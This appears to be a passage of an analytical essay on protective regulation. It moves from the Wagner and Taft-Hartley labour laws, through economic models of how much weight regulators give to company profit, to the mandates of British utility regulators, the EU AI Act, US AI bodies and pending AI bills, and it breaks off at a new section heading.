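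The Board's duty to protect workers did not settle which workers it should favor. If 40 of the 400 were machinists who wanted their own union, a plant-wide vote would leave them outnumbered. The early Board leaned toward plant-wide votes, which suited the new industrial unions of the Congress of Industrial Organizations. The older American Federation of Labor, many of whose unions represented a single craft, accused the Board of bias. After pressure from Congress, the Board retreated to a compromise.

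### What Congress changed in 1947

In the Act's first decade, opponents introduced several hundred bills to amend or repeal it, and all failed. After a wave of strikes in 1945 and 1946, a Republican Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act over President Truman's veto.

| | Wagner Act, 1935 | After Taft-Hartley, 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Five, all by employers | The same five, plus a list for unions, such as coercing workers or refusing to bargain |
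| Workers' rights | To organize, bargain and strike | Also to refrain from doing so |
| Employer speech | No explicit protection, and the Board sometimes treated criticism of a union as interference | Employers may argue against a union if they make no threats or promises |
| Compulsory membership | A contract could limit hiring to union members (a "closed shop") | A contract could only require new hires to join after 30 days, and a state could ban even that |
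| Prosecution | The Board oversaw the prosecutors and then decided the cases | A separate General Counsel, whom the president appoints, decides which cases to bring |

The case for these changes rests on the same concern for the weaker party that had justified the Wagner Act. By 1947 some unions could shut down a whole industry. Under a closed shop, a worker expelled from his union could also lose his job. He was weaker than both his employer and his union, but the original Act gave him rights only against his employer. Creating a separate General Counsel addressed the complaint that it was unfair to employers for the same agency to accuse and judge them.

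The rule on compulsory membership affected unions' finances in a way that Mancur Olson later explained. Suppose a union contract raises each worker's pay by $1,500 a year and dues are $500. A worker who pays dues gains $1,000, but where a state bans compulsory membership, a worker can stop paying and gain the full $1,500 while the others pay for the contract. According to the Cato Institute article, these bans, which were especially popular in the South, made it much harder to organize an entire industry. A firm could then compete by staying non-union and paying less.

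Congress kept the law's original statement of purpose, which encouraged collective bargaining, when it added a declaration about the rights of both employees and employers. White (2026), in *From Industrial Sedition to Industrial Democracy to the End of Unionism*, cites the labor historian James Gross, who argued that the two statements conflict and that each political party can use the law for its own ends. Presidents appoint the Board's members, so they can choose people who prefer one statement or the other.

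### Was the 1935 Act protective at all?

In 2021 President Biden said that federal policy since 1935 had been to encourage organizing and collective bargaining, "not to merely allow or tolerate them". The Competitive Enterprise Institute calls this a misreading. It quotes Senator Wagner telling a 1934 hearing that under his bill every worker would remain "a free man to organize or not to organize as he chooses". The union leader John L. Lewis testified that the bill would not make the government a party to forming unions. Wagner also refused to take a position on closed shops, which he could have required if he had wanted everyone to unionize. The Institute accepts that the Act contains the word "encouraging" but argues that Congress recommended bargaining only where labor conflict was obstructing commerce.

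The last point is the weakest, because the Act required an employer to bargain once a majority chose a union, whether or not anyone was on strike. The language about commerce also has a better explanation. The justices' second ground for ruling against the railroad law in 1908 was that union membership had no real connection to interstate commerce. Congress needed such a connection to regulate the subject at all, so a careful drafter in 1935 would have stressed it whatever the bill's purpose. The policy sentence itself lists two methods, encouraging collective bargaining and protecting workers' freedom of association, and joins them with "and".

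Wagner's remarks about free choice are harder to dismiss, but they do not make the Act neutral. A government can encourage people to buy homes while leaving them free to rent. The Act left the choice to workers but protected it only from interference by employers. If Congress had been equally worried about pressure from unions in 1935, it could have included the right to refrain that it added in 1947.

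The Cato Institute article is no friendlier to unions than the Competitive Enterprise Institute, but it reads Senator Wagner differently. It says Wagner thought workers would have equal bargaining power once unions represented them, and that the Act favored spreading collective bargaining throughout the economy. *Whither the Wagner Act* (Magner, 2024) says he wanted the state to facilitate collective bargaining instead of impeding it. *A Wagner Act for Today* (Cobble, 2017) reports a similar view from the historian Joseph McCartin, who thinks the Act had less to do with freedom of association than with "empowering workers to bargain". This evidence suggests that the 1935 Act had a protective mandate, although it protected the opportunity to organize and did not guarantee the result.

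Some writers on the left also doubt that the Act was protective, because they think it tamed the labor movement. White argues that it offered workers higher pay and legal recognition on condition that they leave control of the workplace to management. In his view, it protected unions that accepted these terms but not those that wanted to run the factory floor themselves or strike whenever they liked. He therefore thinks Taft-Hartley mostly wrote existing practices into law. Organizing Work's *The Wagner Act* (2022) makes a related objection to people who admire the original Act and blame its enemies for everything since. It argues that no one has ever lived under the Wagner Act except as judges interpreted it and Congress amended it. Velazquez (2025), in *Death of Labor Law*, goes furthest, suggesting that dismantling the Act could help revive the labor movement by bringing back open conflict.

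White shows that protection came with conditions, but conditional protection can still be protection. His account does raise the question of who decides what the weaker party wants when an agency protects it, because workers wanted different things. Some organizers wanted control of the machines, while some members wanted a raise.

### What happened to membership and pay

White reports that union membership rose by nearly 11 million in the twelve years after the Wagner Act. Bunk's *Requiem for the Wagner Act* credits the Act with redistributing more power in its first decade than any other government action since Emancipation. The growth in membership is well documented, but it is uncertain how much of it the Act caused.

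Union membership was already rising under the 1933 law, and it grew from about three million that year to eight million at the end of the decade. More than half of the 11 million therefore joined after that, when war production had created a shortage of labor. Organizers also took great risks. Some won recognition through sit-down strikes in 1936 and 1937, while many employers were still defying the Act, which the Supreme Court did not uphold until April 1937. White also attributes later growth to the Cold War economy, low immigration and a favorable political consensus.

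The most ambitious attempt to separate these causes is *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021), by Henry Farber, Daniel Herbst, Ilyana Kuziemko and Suresh Naidu. Economists had little data on individual union members from before 1973, so the paper uses old opinion polls, mostly Gallup's, that covered about 980,000 people from 1936 onward. Union households earned roughly 10 to 20 percent more than similar non-union households, and this advantage changed little over the decades, but the makeup of union membership changed a good deal. When unions were at their largest, in the middle of the century, their members were less educated and more often nonwhite than other workers, so the extra pay went to people who would otherwise have earned less.

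Farber and his co-authors also tested whether unions made the whole country more equal, since higher pay for members does not by itself show this. They compared states by how much two outside events had raised union membership: the legal recognition of unions in 1935 and the labor policy of the Second World War. Inequality fell more in states where these events had raised membership more. They conclude that unions explain a significant share of the large fall in inequality between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s.

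This is better evidence than a national trend, but it measures the effect of unions, and the Wagner Act was only one reason they grew. War production was also concentrated in certain states and may have raised factory wages there even without unions.

The effect of Taft-Hartley is no easier to isolate. The share of private-sector workers in unions peaked at about 35 percent in the early 1950s, according to the Cato Institute article, and has fallen ever since. White puts it at around 6 percent today. The timing is consistent with the 1947 law having caused the decline, but the total number of union members kept growing until the late 1970s, when it reached 21 million. By then unions also faced automation, foreign competition and employers who were more willing to break the law. The Board held an average of more than 7,500 elections a year in the 1970s, but it has not held more than 2,000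 in any year since 2009. Even the strongly pro-union Board of the Biden years did not reverse the decline, which suggests that sympathetic officials can do little with the same statute and weak remedies.

The Cato Institute article still counts the Act as a success, because its first aim was industrial peace. Labor disputes that once ended with the National Guard being called in now rarely turn violent. The article argues that union membership has fallen partly because of this success. Union contracts raise firms' costs, so non-union firms can undercut them, and other laws now guarantee safety and minimum pay to everyone. A union supporter can see the same record as a failure, because the statute listed both peace and equal bargaining power as goals without ranking them.

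### Workers the Act left out

From the start, the Act excluded farm workers and domestic servants, who were among the lowest-paid workers in the country and, in the South, were often Black. It also excluded government employees and railroad workers, though the latter had a law of their own. Taft-Hartley then excluded supervisors and independent contractors. The contractor exclusion still affects people who drive or deliver for an app.

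The NAACP, the civil rights organization, urged Wagner to include a ban on racial discrimination, but the bill passed without one. Some unions admitted only white members. If such a union won a closed shop, the law protected its power to keep Black workers out of the plant.

### What carries over to AI

The Wagner Act mainly helped the weaker side build an organization of its own. The Board protected organizers and counted votes, but the union hired the negotiators, collected the dues and decided what to ask for. The European equality bodies that would help the rejected accounts clerk gather evidence and go to court for her, but they don't leave her with an organization that lasts beyond her case.

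A union is a lasting organization, so it can check over time whether an employer keeps its promises, and it gives elected officials a reason to defend the law. According to George Stigler's theory, a protective law needs a constituency with money and votes. The Wagner Act enlarged its own constituency, which helps explain why several hundred hostile bills failed before one passed. An agency that represents only scattered individuals has few such defenders when a legislature tries to cut its budget.

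The labor-law model transfers best to people who share an employer. Warehouse staff whose software sets their pace can vote for a union and bargain over the settings. But the 15,000 people who have joined the age claim against Workday applied to many companies. They have no common workplace for an election, and they cannot strike against an employer that never hired them. The 100 million users of AI assistants are even more scattered. A legislature could fund associations for such groups or give them a right to see the evidence, but the result would be much weaker than a union. If it did, the ban on company-financed unions would be worth copying, since an AI company could easily pay for a friendly users' group.

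Even where workers can organize, collective bargaining may not cover the decisions that matter most. White blames the New Deal settlement for what he calls "the unchecked advance of artificial intelligence" at work, because unions gave up control over machinery in exchange for pay. Legislators who wanted to protect bargaining over AI would have to decide whether it covers the choice to install a system or only the wages of the people who work under it.

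Because unions and employers bargained over wages themselves, the Board also never had to decide how much a dollar of lost profit should count against a dollar of higher wages. An agency that sets the rules for applicants or consumers has to weigh one side's losses against the other's gains itself.

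## How much a regulator's objective should count company profits

Economists reduce this weighing to a single number. They write the regulator's objective as

consumer benefit + α × company profit

where α, the profit weight, is the value from 0 to 1 that the regulator gives to a dollar of profit compared with a dollar of consumer benefit. A regulator with a weight of 1 counts everyone's dollars equally. A regulator with a weight of 0 ignores profit and is said to apply a consumer standard.

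The weight a regulator gives to profits can decide a case. The screening tool discussed earlier saved employers $3 million and cost job applicants $2 million. If we treat applicants as the consumers, a regulator that counts profits more than two-thirds as much as applicants' losses would allow the tool, and one that counts them less would ban it.

Legislators may want the regulator to give profits a low weight because they care more about customers than about shareholders, who tend to be richer and may live abroad. Whether taxes would redistribute the money better is a separate dispute. Some economists argue that legislators can serve their own values better by appointing a regulator who does not share them.

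### A firm that hides its costs

In *Consumer Standards as a Strategic Device to Mitigate Ratchet Effects*, Fiocco and Strausz (2014) analyze a monopoly that provides a public service and alone knows its costs. Suppose the service is worth $10 million a year to a town and costs the firm either $4 million or $8 million, and the regulator offers a take-it-or-leave-it price. If the price is $8 million, the firm always accepts, customers gain $2 million, and a low-cost firm makes a profit of $4 million. If the price is $4 million, only a low-cost firm accepts. Customers then gain $6 million, but if costs are high, the town goes without the service.

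The regulator stops paying the high price once the chance of a low-cost firm reaches

2 / (2 + 4 × (1 − α))

The 2 is what customers lose when a high-cost firm shuts down, and the 4 is the extra profit that a low-cost firm makes at the high price. The threshold is 0.5 with a profit weight of one half and 0.33 under a consumer standard. A regulator with a weight of 1 always pays the high price, because it values the $4 million equally whether customers or the firm get it.

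If the chance of low costs is 0.4, the regulator that gives profit a weight of one half pays $8 million. Customers gain $2 million and the firm's expected profit is $1.6 million, for a total of $3.6 million. Under a consumer standard, the regulator offers $4 million. Customers' expected gain rises to $2.4 million, but the firm makes no profit, so the total is also $2.4 million. The total falls by $1.2 million because a high-cost firm would no longer provide the service. A Congress that valued profit at one half would rate the first outcome at $2.8 million and the second at $2.4 million, so it would regret imposing the consumer standard.

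### What a second year changes

The calculation changes if the firm and the regulator meet again the next year and the regulator cannot commit to a price in advance. Suppose there are 120 such towns, each with its own monopoly, and costs are low in 90 of them. Congress still values profit at one half.

Ideally, the regulator would announce a price of $4 million for both years and keep to it, so that a low-cost firm would gain nothing by holding out. But if every low-cost firm accepted in the first year, the regulator would know that any firm that refused had high costs. It would then want to pay that firm $8 million in the second year, since a gain of $2 million for the town is better than none. Low-cost firms can anticipate this, so some of them will refuse $4 million now, hoping for $8 million later. Economists call this kind of problem the ratchet effect, in which firms conceal how efficient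 they are because the regulator will use the information against them in later years.

The regulator will hold out for $4 million in the second year only if enough of the firms that refused are bluffing, and the required share is the same as in the one-year case. With a weight of one half, bluffers must make up half of the firms that refused, so 30 low-cost firms refuse along with the 30 high-cost ones, and 60 towns get the service. Under a consumer standard, the required share is one-third, so only 15 low-cost firms refuse and 75 towns get the service.

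With only 60 towns accepting, the regulator with a weight of one half would rather pay $8 million everywhere in the first year and wait until the second to offer $4 million. The first-year results, in millions, are:

| Regulator | Price offered | Towns with service | Customers' gain | Profit | Value to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able to commit to a price for both years | $4 | 90 | $540 | $0 | $540 |
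| Shares Congress's weight, cannot commit | $8 | 120 | $240 | $360 | $420 |
| Consumer standard, cannot commit | $4 | 75 | $450 | $0 | $450 |

The second year is the same in all three cases, with 90 towns buying at $4 million. The inability to commit therefore costs Congress $120 million, and the consumer standard recovers $30 million of it. The tougher regulator does better because firms more readily believe it will refuse to raise the price.

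With these costs, Congress gains from a consumer standard only if the chance of a low-cost firm is above 0.71 and the second year counts for at least three-quarters as much as the first. If the second year counts for less, a regulator that gives profits the same weight as Congress does can do better by paying low-cost firms extra at the start to reveal their low costs.

The gain in this example also depends on Congress's own measure of value, which already discounts profit. In plain dollars, the first-year total falls from $600 million to $450 million. If Congress counted profit in full, the threshold would rise from 0.71 to 1 and a consumer standard would never help. Fiocco and Strausz therefore show that a legislature with a mild preference for consumers can gain from a regulator with an extreme preference for them, but their result gives a neutral legislature no reason to choose such a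 regulator.

### The case for a friendlier regulator

Evans, Levine and colleagues (2011) studied the same problem in *Delegation to Independent Regulators and the Ratchet Effect* and made the opposite recommendation. In their model, the project always goes ahead, and the regulator reimburses the firm's costs and adds a reward. An efficient firm fears that the regulator will cut its reward once it has shown how low its costs can be. If the regulator is friendlier to industry than the government is, it will let the firm keep some profit later, so the firm demands less now to reveal that it is efficient.

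In the main simulation, the government counted profit in full. It gained by appointing a regulator who valued a dollar of profit at between $1.25 and $1.45, a weight above the usual limit of 1. This closed about 15 percent of the gap between ordinary regulation and what a fully informed government could achieve. Appointing a regulator who valued profit even more made outcomes much worse, and governments with a strong preference for equality gained nothing from a regulator who favored companies.

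Each model offers a remedy for a different promise that a regulator would like to make but cannot keep. Fiocco and Strausz study the promise to stay strict with a firm that claims high costs, while Evans and colleagues study the promise to stay generous to a firm that reveals low ones. A legislature would have to know which problem is worse in a given industry before it could use either result. Fiocco and Strausz prove their result, but only for a very simple firm. Evans and colleagues allow the firm to work harder to cut its costs, but had to rely on simulations for their main conclusion.

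Both teams borrowed their approach from the economics of inflation. A central bank that cares as much about jobs as the public does will be tempted to raise employment by letting prices rise faster than people expect. Workers anticipate this and ask for higher wages, so inflation rises but employment doesn't. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argued that society can therefore gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, but that employment then swings more widely when a large shock hits supply. He concluded that the ideal banker puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation.

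Environmental rules can fail in the same way. A government might promise a high carbon tax so that firms will invest in cleaner equipment, then cut the tax after they invest to lower energy prices. Firms that expect the cut will not invest. In *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation*, Hepburn, Helm and Mash (2004) proposed a remedy adapted from monetary policy. In *Delegation, Commitment, and the Regulatory Mandate*, Besanko and Spulber (1992) had already studied a pollution regulator that cannot commit to a standard before the firm decides how much to produce. They found that legislators should choose a regulator who weights profits differently than they do. But Fiocco and Strausz (2012) note in an earlier version of their paper that the regulator's weight could be higher or lower than the legislators', depending on whether the regulator's action makes the firm's own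 action more or less profitable.

### Mergers and lobbying

The argument for a consumer standard can also be made when the government values a dollar equally whether it goes to firms or consumers. *Consumer Surplus vs. Welfare Standard in a Political Economy Model* (Neven and Röller, 2000) examines this case for an agency that approves or blocks mergers. Firms can lobby the agency, but consumers cannot.

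Suppose firms must spend $2 for every dollar's worth of favors that reaches the officials, who treat each dollar of favors like a dollar of whatever they are supposed to protect. Three invented mergers, with amounts in millions, show what happens:

| Firms gain | Consumers lose | Agency that counts every dollar | Agency with a consumer standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $80 | Approves after $40 of lobbying, wrongly | Blocks, rightly |
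| $100 | $70 | Approves, rightly | Blocks, wrongly |
| $120 | $20 | Approves, rightly | Approves after $40 of lobbying, rightly |

The first merger would reduce total welfare by $20 million. If the agency judges mergers by total welfare, the firms can win approval with $20 million worth of favors, which cost them $40 million. If it looked only at the consumers' $80 million loss, they would need to spend $160 million, which is more than the merger is worth to them. The consumer standard makes bad mergers too expensive to lobby through, but it also blocks some good ones. Lobbying even improves the agency's decisions under this standard, since the third merger would have been blocked without it.

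Neven and Röller conclude that neither standard is always better. The consumer standard works better when mergers are large and when the agency works out of public view, because secrecy makes favors easier to deliver. They suggested that the European Union should perhaps keep its emphasis on consumers unless it made its merger reviews much more transparent. They add that if consumers could lobby as effectively as firms, an agency that weighed profits and consumer gains equally would make no wrong decisions, although everyone would still waste money on lobbying. Favoring consumers therefore compensates for their lack of influence, and might be unnecessary if they gained it.

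A neutral government might have another reason, besides lobbying, to want a merger agency that favors consumers. Fridolfsson (2007), in *A Consumer Surplus Defense in Merger Control*, argues that blocking a good merger can increase total welfare if the firms would then pursue a better one. If a merger would add $10 million to total welfare but rejecting it would lead the firms to a deal that adds $30 million, the agency should reject it. Officials who considered only the first proposal would approve it unless a bias toward consumers led them to reject it.

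### What British regulators must do

No statute assigns profits a numerical weight, but British law comes close to a consumer standard for some utilities. Under the *Electricity Act 1989*, the principal objective of Ofgem, the energy regulator, is to protect "existing and future" consumers. Legislators have since broadened consumers' interests to include the government's compliance with its target of net zero carbon emissions by 2050.

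In April 2026 the UK government published a review setting out plans to replace Ofgem's single objective with three equal ones, for consumer protection, net zero and economic growth, according to Argus Media's *UK gives energy regulator growth and net zero mandates* (2026). Ofgem's duties to promote competition and to ensure companies can finance their work would no longer be separate duties, according to CMS's *Ofgem Review Final Report*, a law firm's summary. The changes depend on Parliament passing an Energy Independence Bill.

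Ministers pressed Ofgem on growth without waiting for the bill. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Draft social and environmental guidance to the Gas and Electricity Markets Authority* (2026) asks the regulator to consider how to encourage network companies to buy equipment assembled in Britain. It also urges transmission line owners to base at least 10 percent of their scoring of bids on domestic manufacturing and related aims. Suppose a British transformer costs $11 million and an equally good imported one costs $10 million. If consumer protection comes first, Ofgem has to explain how bill payers benefit from the extra $1 million. With three equal objectives, it could justify the purchase by pointing to the jobs created. The draft still mentions value for money for bill payers, but it does not specify how much more they should pay.

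The water regulator, Ofwat, has a different set of duties. According to its *Our duties*, as it stood in June 2026, it must further a "consumer objective" and make sure that companies can finance their work, in particular by earning reasonable returns on their capital. Ofwat therefore has to allow enough profit to keep investors willing to pay for pipes, but it doesn't count any profit above that level in a company's favor. The regulator in Fiocco and Strausz's model faces the same limit, since no firm will provide the service at a loss. Despite its consumer duty, Ofwat faced public anger over sewage spills and company debts, and in July 2025 the government announced that it would abolish Ofwat.

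The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how banks and other financial firms treat their customers, favours consumers less strongly. It must secure "an appropriate degree of protection for consumers", protect the integrity of the financial system, and promote competition in consumers' interests. It must also take into account the principle that consumers should take responsibility for their own decisions. In 2023 Parliament added a secondary objective, to support the growth and international competitiveness of the British economy, including the financial sector. The FCA may pursue this objective only in ways that are compatible with its main ones, whereas Ofgem's three objectives would rank equally.

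The models support a clear ranking of the regulator's goals, because favoring one side changes a firm's behavior only if the firm can predict it. A company that knows its regulator ignores profit may stop misstating its costs. If the regulator has three equal goals, the company has reason to wait to see which one officials put first that year.

### Promoting an industry and policing it

Some American agencies have had a duty both to help an industry grow and to keep it safe. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging and regulating the new industry. By the early 1970s critics, including some scientists in the commission's laboratories, were accusing it of playing down doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would work. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission. It gave responsibility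 for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved research and development to a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a similar pair of duties from 1958. In May 1996 a fire in the cargo hold brought down a ValuJet airliner in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Accident investigators had urged the FAA to require fire detection and suppression in such holds, but the agency had decided the benefits would not justify the cost to airlines. Congress revised the FAA's mandate that year to emphasize safety more, though the law still requires it to encourage the development of civil aviation.

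A duty to promote an industry goes further than a profit weight of 1. A regulator that counts all dollars equally would let a company fail if its product did more harm than good, but officials whose job includes making the industry grow would see that as their own failure. An agency that both promotes and regulates an industry does have one advantage, because officials who only police safety are blamed for accidents but not for the benefits people miss when a useful technology arrives late. If a reactor never opens and a coal plant runs in its place, the people who breathe the smoke are unlikely to blame the nuclear regulator. Congress seems to have worried about this in 2024, when it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy.

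Changing the FAA's mandate also did not make it independent enough of the industry. The agency continued to let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft, including the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA lacked the staff and expertise to do all the work itself, and rewording its mandate could not provide them.

### Harms that are not prices

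The economists' models concern prices, where every extra dollar of profit comes from a customer. Many of the harms people fear from AI aren't transfers like this. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would prevent an accident that would do $50 million of damage. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 20, the expected damage is $2.5 million, and even a regulator that counts profit in full would require the safeguard. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected damage is only $500,000, and the regulator would require the safeguard only if it gave profit a weight below one half. So the profit weight matters in close cases, but disagreement about the odds can matter more.

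Giving profit zero weight also works badly for safeguards. In the pricing models, the regulator still has to offer the company enough to keep the service. But a regulator that ignored profit when setting safety rules would demand every safeguard with any benefit, unless the company passed on the cost or withdrew the product. A duty like Ofwat's, which limits what the regulator can take from companies, would help to prevent this.

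The consumer standard can also protect the wrong people. The customers for hiring software are employers, who may like it because it rejects applicants cheaply. A regulator with a duty to consumers could lower the price of the software that rejected the accounts clerk without helping her. It also would not have to consider bystanders, such as people who live near a failed power grid. For AI, a legislature therefore has to decide whose benefits to count before it decides how much weight to give profit.

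One part of the theory probably does apply to AI, which is that companies have reason to hide how cheaply they could comply. *How Green Should Environmental Regulators Be?* (Heyes and Kapur, 2010) has the closest model, in which a regulator sets a pollution limit after seeing what cleaning technology exists. A polluter that invents a cheaper method can expect a stricter limit, so it does too little research. If a tougher regulator would lead it to do more research, legislators should appoint one who cares about pollution more than they do. An AI company would have a similar reason not to look for an inexpensive way to reduce errors in its hiring software, or to keep quiet if it found one.

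But Heyes and Kapur get the reverse result when an outside specialist invents the method and can charge a high price for it. A stricter limit then means more sales, so the specialist may spend too much on research. The polluter also wastes money developing inferior methods only to bargain down the specialist's price. If a greener regulator would encourage the specialist to spend even more, legislators should choose one who cares less about pollution than they do. How much an AI regulator should count company profits could likewise depend on whether AI companies develop safeguards themselves or buy them from specialists, which may vary by safeguard.

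## What current AI bodies and bills are told to do

Legislators have already settled many of these questions for AI, though seldom by discussing profits. A public body's founding text usually names the people it should serve and sets out what it can force a company to do. It may also tell the body to help the industry grow. Five examples differ on all of these points:

| Body | Whom its founding text names | Duty to promote AI | What it can compel |
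|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office and national authorities | People whose health, safety or rights AI could harm | Yes, alongside protection | Documents, access to models, corrections, recalls, fines |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | American industry, and the country's security | Yes | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute | "The UK and humanity" | No | Nothing |
| South Korea's science ministry | The public, including people whom AI decisions affect | Yes, at length | Inspections, corrections, small fines |
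| California Privacy Protection Agency | Consumers, including job applicants | No, but it must consider the effect on businesses | Documents, audits, corrections, fines |

### Protective laws and impartial officials

The purposes listed in the first article of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, but also promoting the uptake of AI and supporting innovation. A later article requires the national authorities that enforce the Act to work "independently, impartially and without bias". Protection and impartiality are compatible because, as Brad Hooker argued, an official can apply a one-sided rule evenly. If the accounts clerk had applied for a job in Lyon, a French inspector would have to treat French and American software vendors alike, but would check both against standards that exist for the clerk's benefit.

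National authorities oversee most AI systems, including hiring software, which the Act classifies as high-risk. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the general-purpose models behind products like chatbots. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to a model, order changes, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article on impartiality does not cover the AI Office, whose superiors at the Commission also want Europe to build more AI.

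The rules for hiring software were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. The delay would not change the Act's purpose, but the people the rules are meant to protect would have to wait longer for that protection.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, aims both to protect people's rights and dignity and to make the country more competitive. Much of it is industrial policy, such as support for data centers, training and start-ups. The science ministry runs these programs and also enforces the safety rules, so it both promotes and regulates the industry, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power. The Act gives people seriously affected by an AI decision a claim to a meaningful explanation.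 But the largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

California's privacy agency is the closest American equivalent to an AI regulator that protects weaker parties. Voters created it in 2020 to protect "the fundamental privacy rights of natural persons". That mandate reaches AI because software that judges people almost always needs their personal data. From January 2027, the agency's rules on automated decisions will cover hiring, lending and housing. A rejected job applicant could then ask the employer how its software worked and how it led to the rejection.

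The same statute directs the agency to balance stronger privacy with attention to the impact on businesses. An early draft of the rules covered software that substantially helped a person make a decision. Business groups and Governor Gavin Newsom objected to the cost, and in 2025 the agency narrowed the rules to software that replaces human judgment or comes close to it. An employer can now avoid the rules if a recruiter who understands the software's scores reviews each one and makes the decision. That may be a reasonable compromise, since a person would at least review the clerk's application, and it is hard to call it a departure from a mandate that includes attention to businesses.

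### Testers without powers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute both test advanced models, but neither can order a company to do anything. Their governments announced them as AI Safety Institutes in November 2023 and renamed them in 2025.

The British institute is close to neutral. Its founding paper gave it the task of minimizing "surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI and stated that it was not a regulator. When the government renamed it in February 2025, ministers said it would not focus on bias, so the clerk's problem falls outside its work. The American center sides with the industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the industry's main point of contact in the federal government and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other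 countries.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (the most advanced AI models), according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### What the bills in Congress would do

Days later Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would write CAISI into law for three years and give it five purposes: American leadership in AI research, faster and more secure adoption, a more secure technology industry, lower national security risks, and help for companies with best practices and information sharing. None of them mentions workers or consumers. Workers do appear in CAISI's duties, which include listing occupations that should get priority for training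 to help deploy AI.

Trahan nevertheless said in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft "protects workers". The provisions that could support her claim are outside CAISI. Employers already have to warn workers before many mass layoffs, and the draft would require the notice to estimate AI's share of the job losses and describe any retraining where AI was a substantial factor. A company cutting 300 jobs could meet this requirement by writing in good faith that AI accounted for 40 percent of them. The requirement includes no duty to retrain or compensate anyone.

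The draft's whistleblower section is stronger. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of any federal law related to AI, including laws against discrimination. If a company fired an engineer for telling the authorities that its hiring software illegally screened out people with disabilities, she could get her job back and twice her lost pay. Her employer could not make her waive this right. The clerk might gain more from this section than from anything CAISI would do, because the engineer can see records that the clerk cannot.

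The draft's safety rules concern catastrophes. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and submit to audits twice a year by licensed private firms, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. The auditors would check whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a neutral test in Sidgwick's sense. Suppose a model would bring $30 billion in benefits, mostly to its developer and customers, and has a 1 in 100 chance of enabling an attack that does $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes, even if the victims of an attack would never have used it.

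In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a bill, the *FRONTIER Act*. According to their announcement on Capitol Releases, they had spent seven weeks collecting feedback and kept only the parts concerning the Commerce Department, which leaves out the layoff notices. The bill keeps the test that weighs benefits against risk. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension could last up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

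The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. Biased hiring software that cost 40,000 applicants $50,000 each in pay would do $2 billion in harm, but lost wages probably would not count as property damage, and thousands of separate rejections are hardly a single incident. The bill would protect the general public from rare disasters and leave everyday harms to other laws.

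The new regulator would be an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the only basis for the office is a single line in the bill's definitions, which says that the Commerce Secretary appoints its head but not whose interests the Under Secretary should serve. The bill does give detailed instructions for the job. For example, the Under Secretary may raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that bring companies under the law. As developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, some could escape the rules until Congress changed the law.

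In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a much stricter bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. A developer could not release an advanced model until it met the program's criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The developer would have to give the department all relevant information about the model, Reason (2025) reports, and could face a fine of $1 million a day.

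Unlike the House bills, the senators' bill opens by naming civil liberties and "healthy labor and other markets" among the things AI puts at risk. Blumenthal said in a statement on Capitol Releases that the program would scrutinize models for threats to both. But the bill names them in a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that creates no duties. The Energy Department also has far more expertise in nuclear weapons than in hiring. If the bill passed, workers would have a strong regulator but no assurance that it would ever block a model to protect them.

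AI companies have written proposals too. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the leaked bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could order the block first and defend it afterward. The leaked bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise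 enough" and would be rewritten.

### Who objected, and to what

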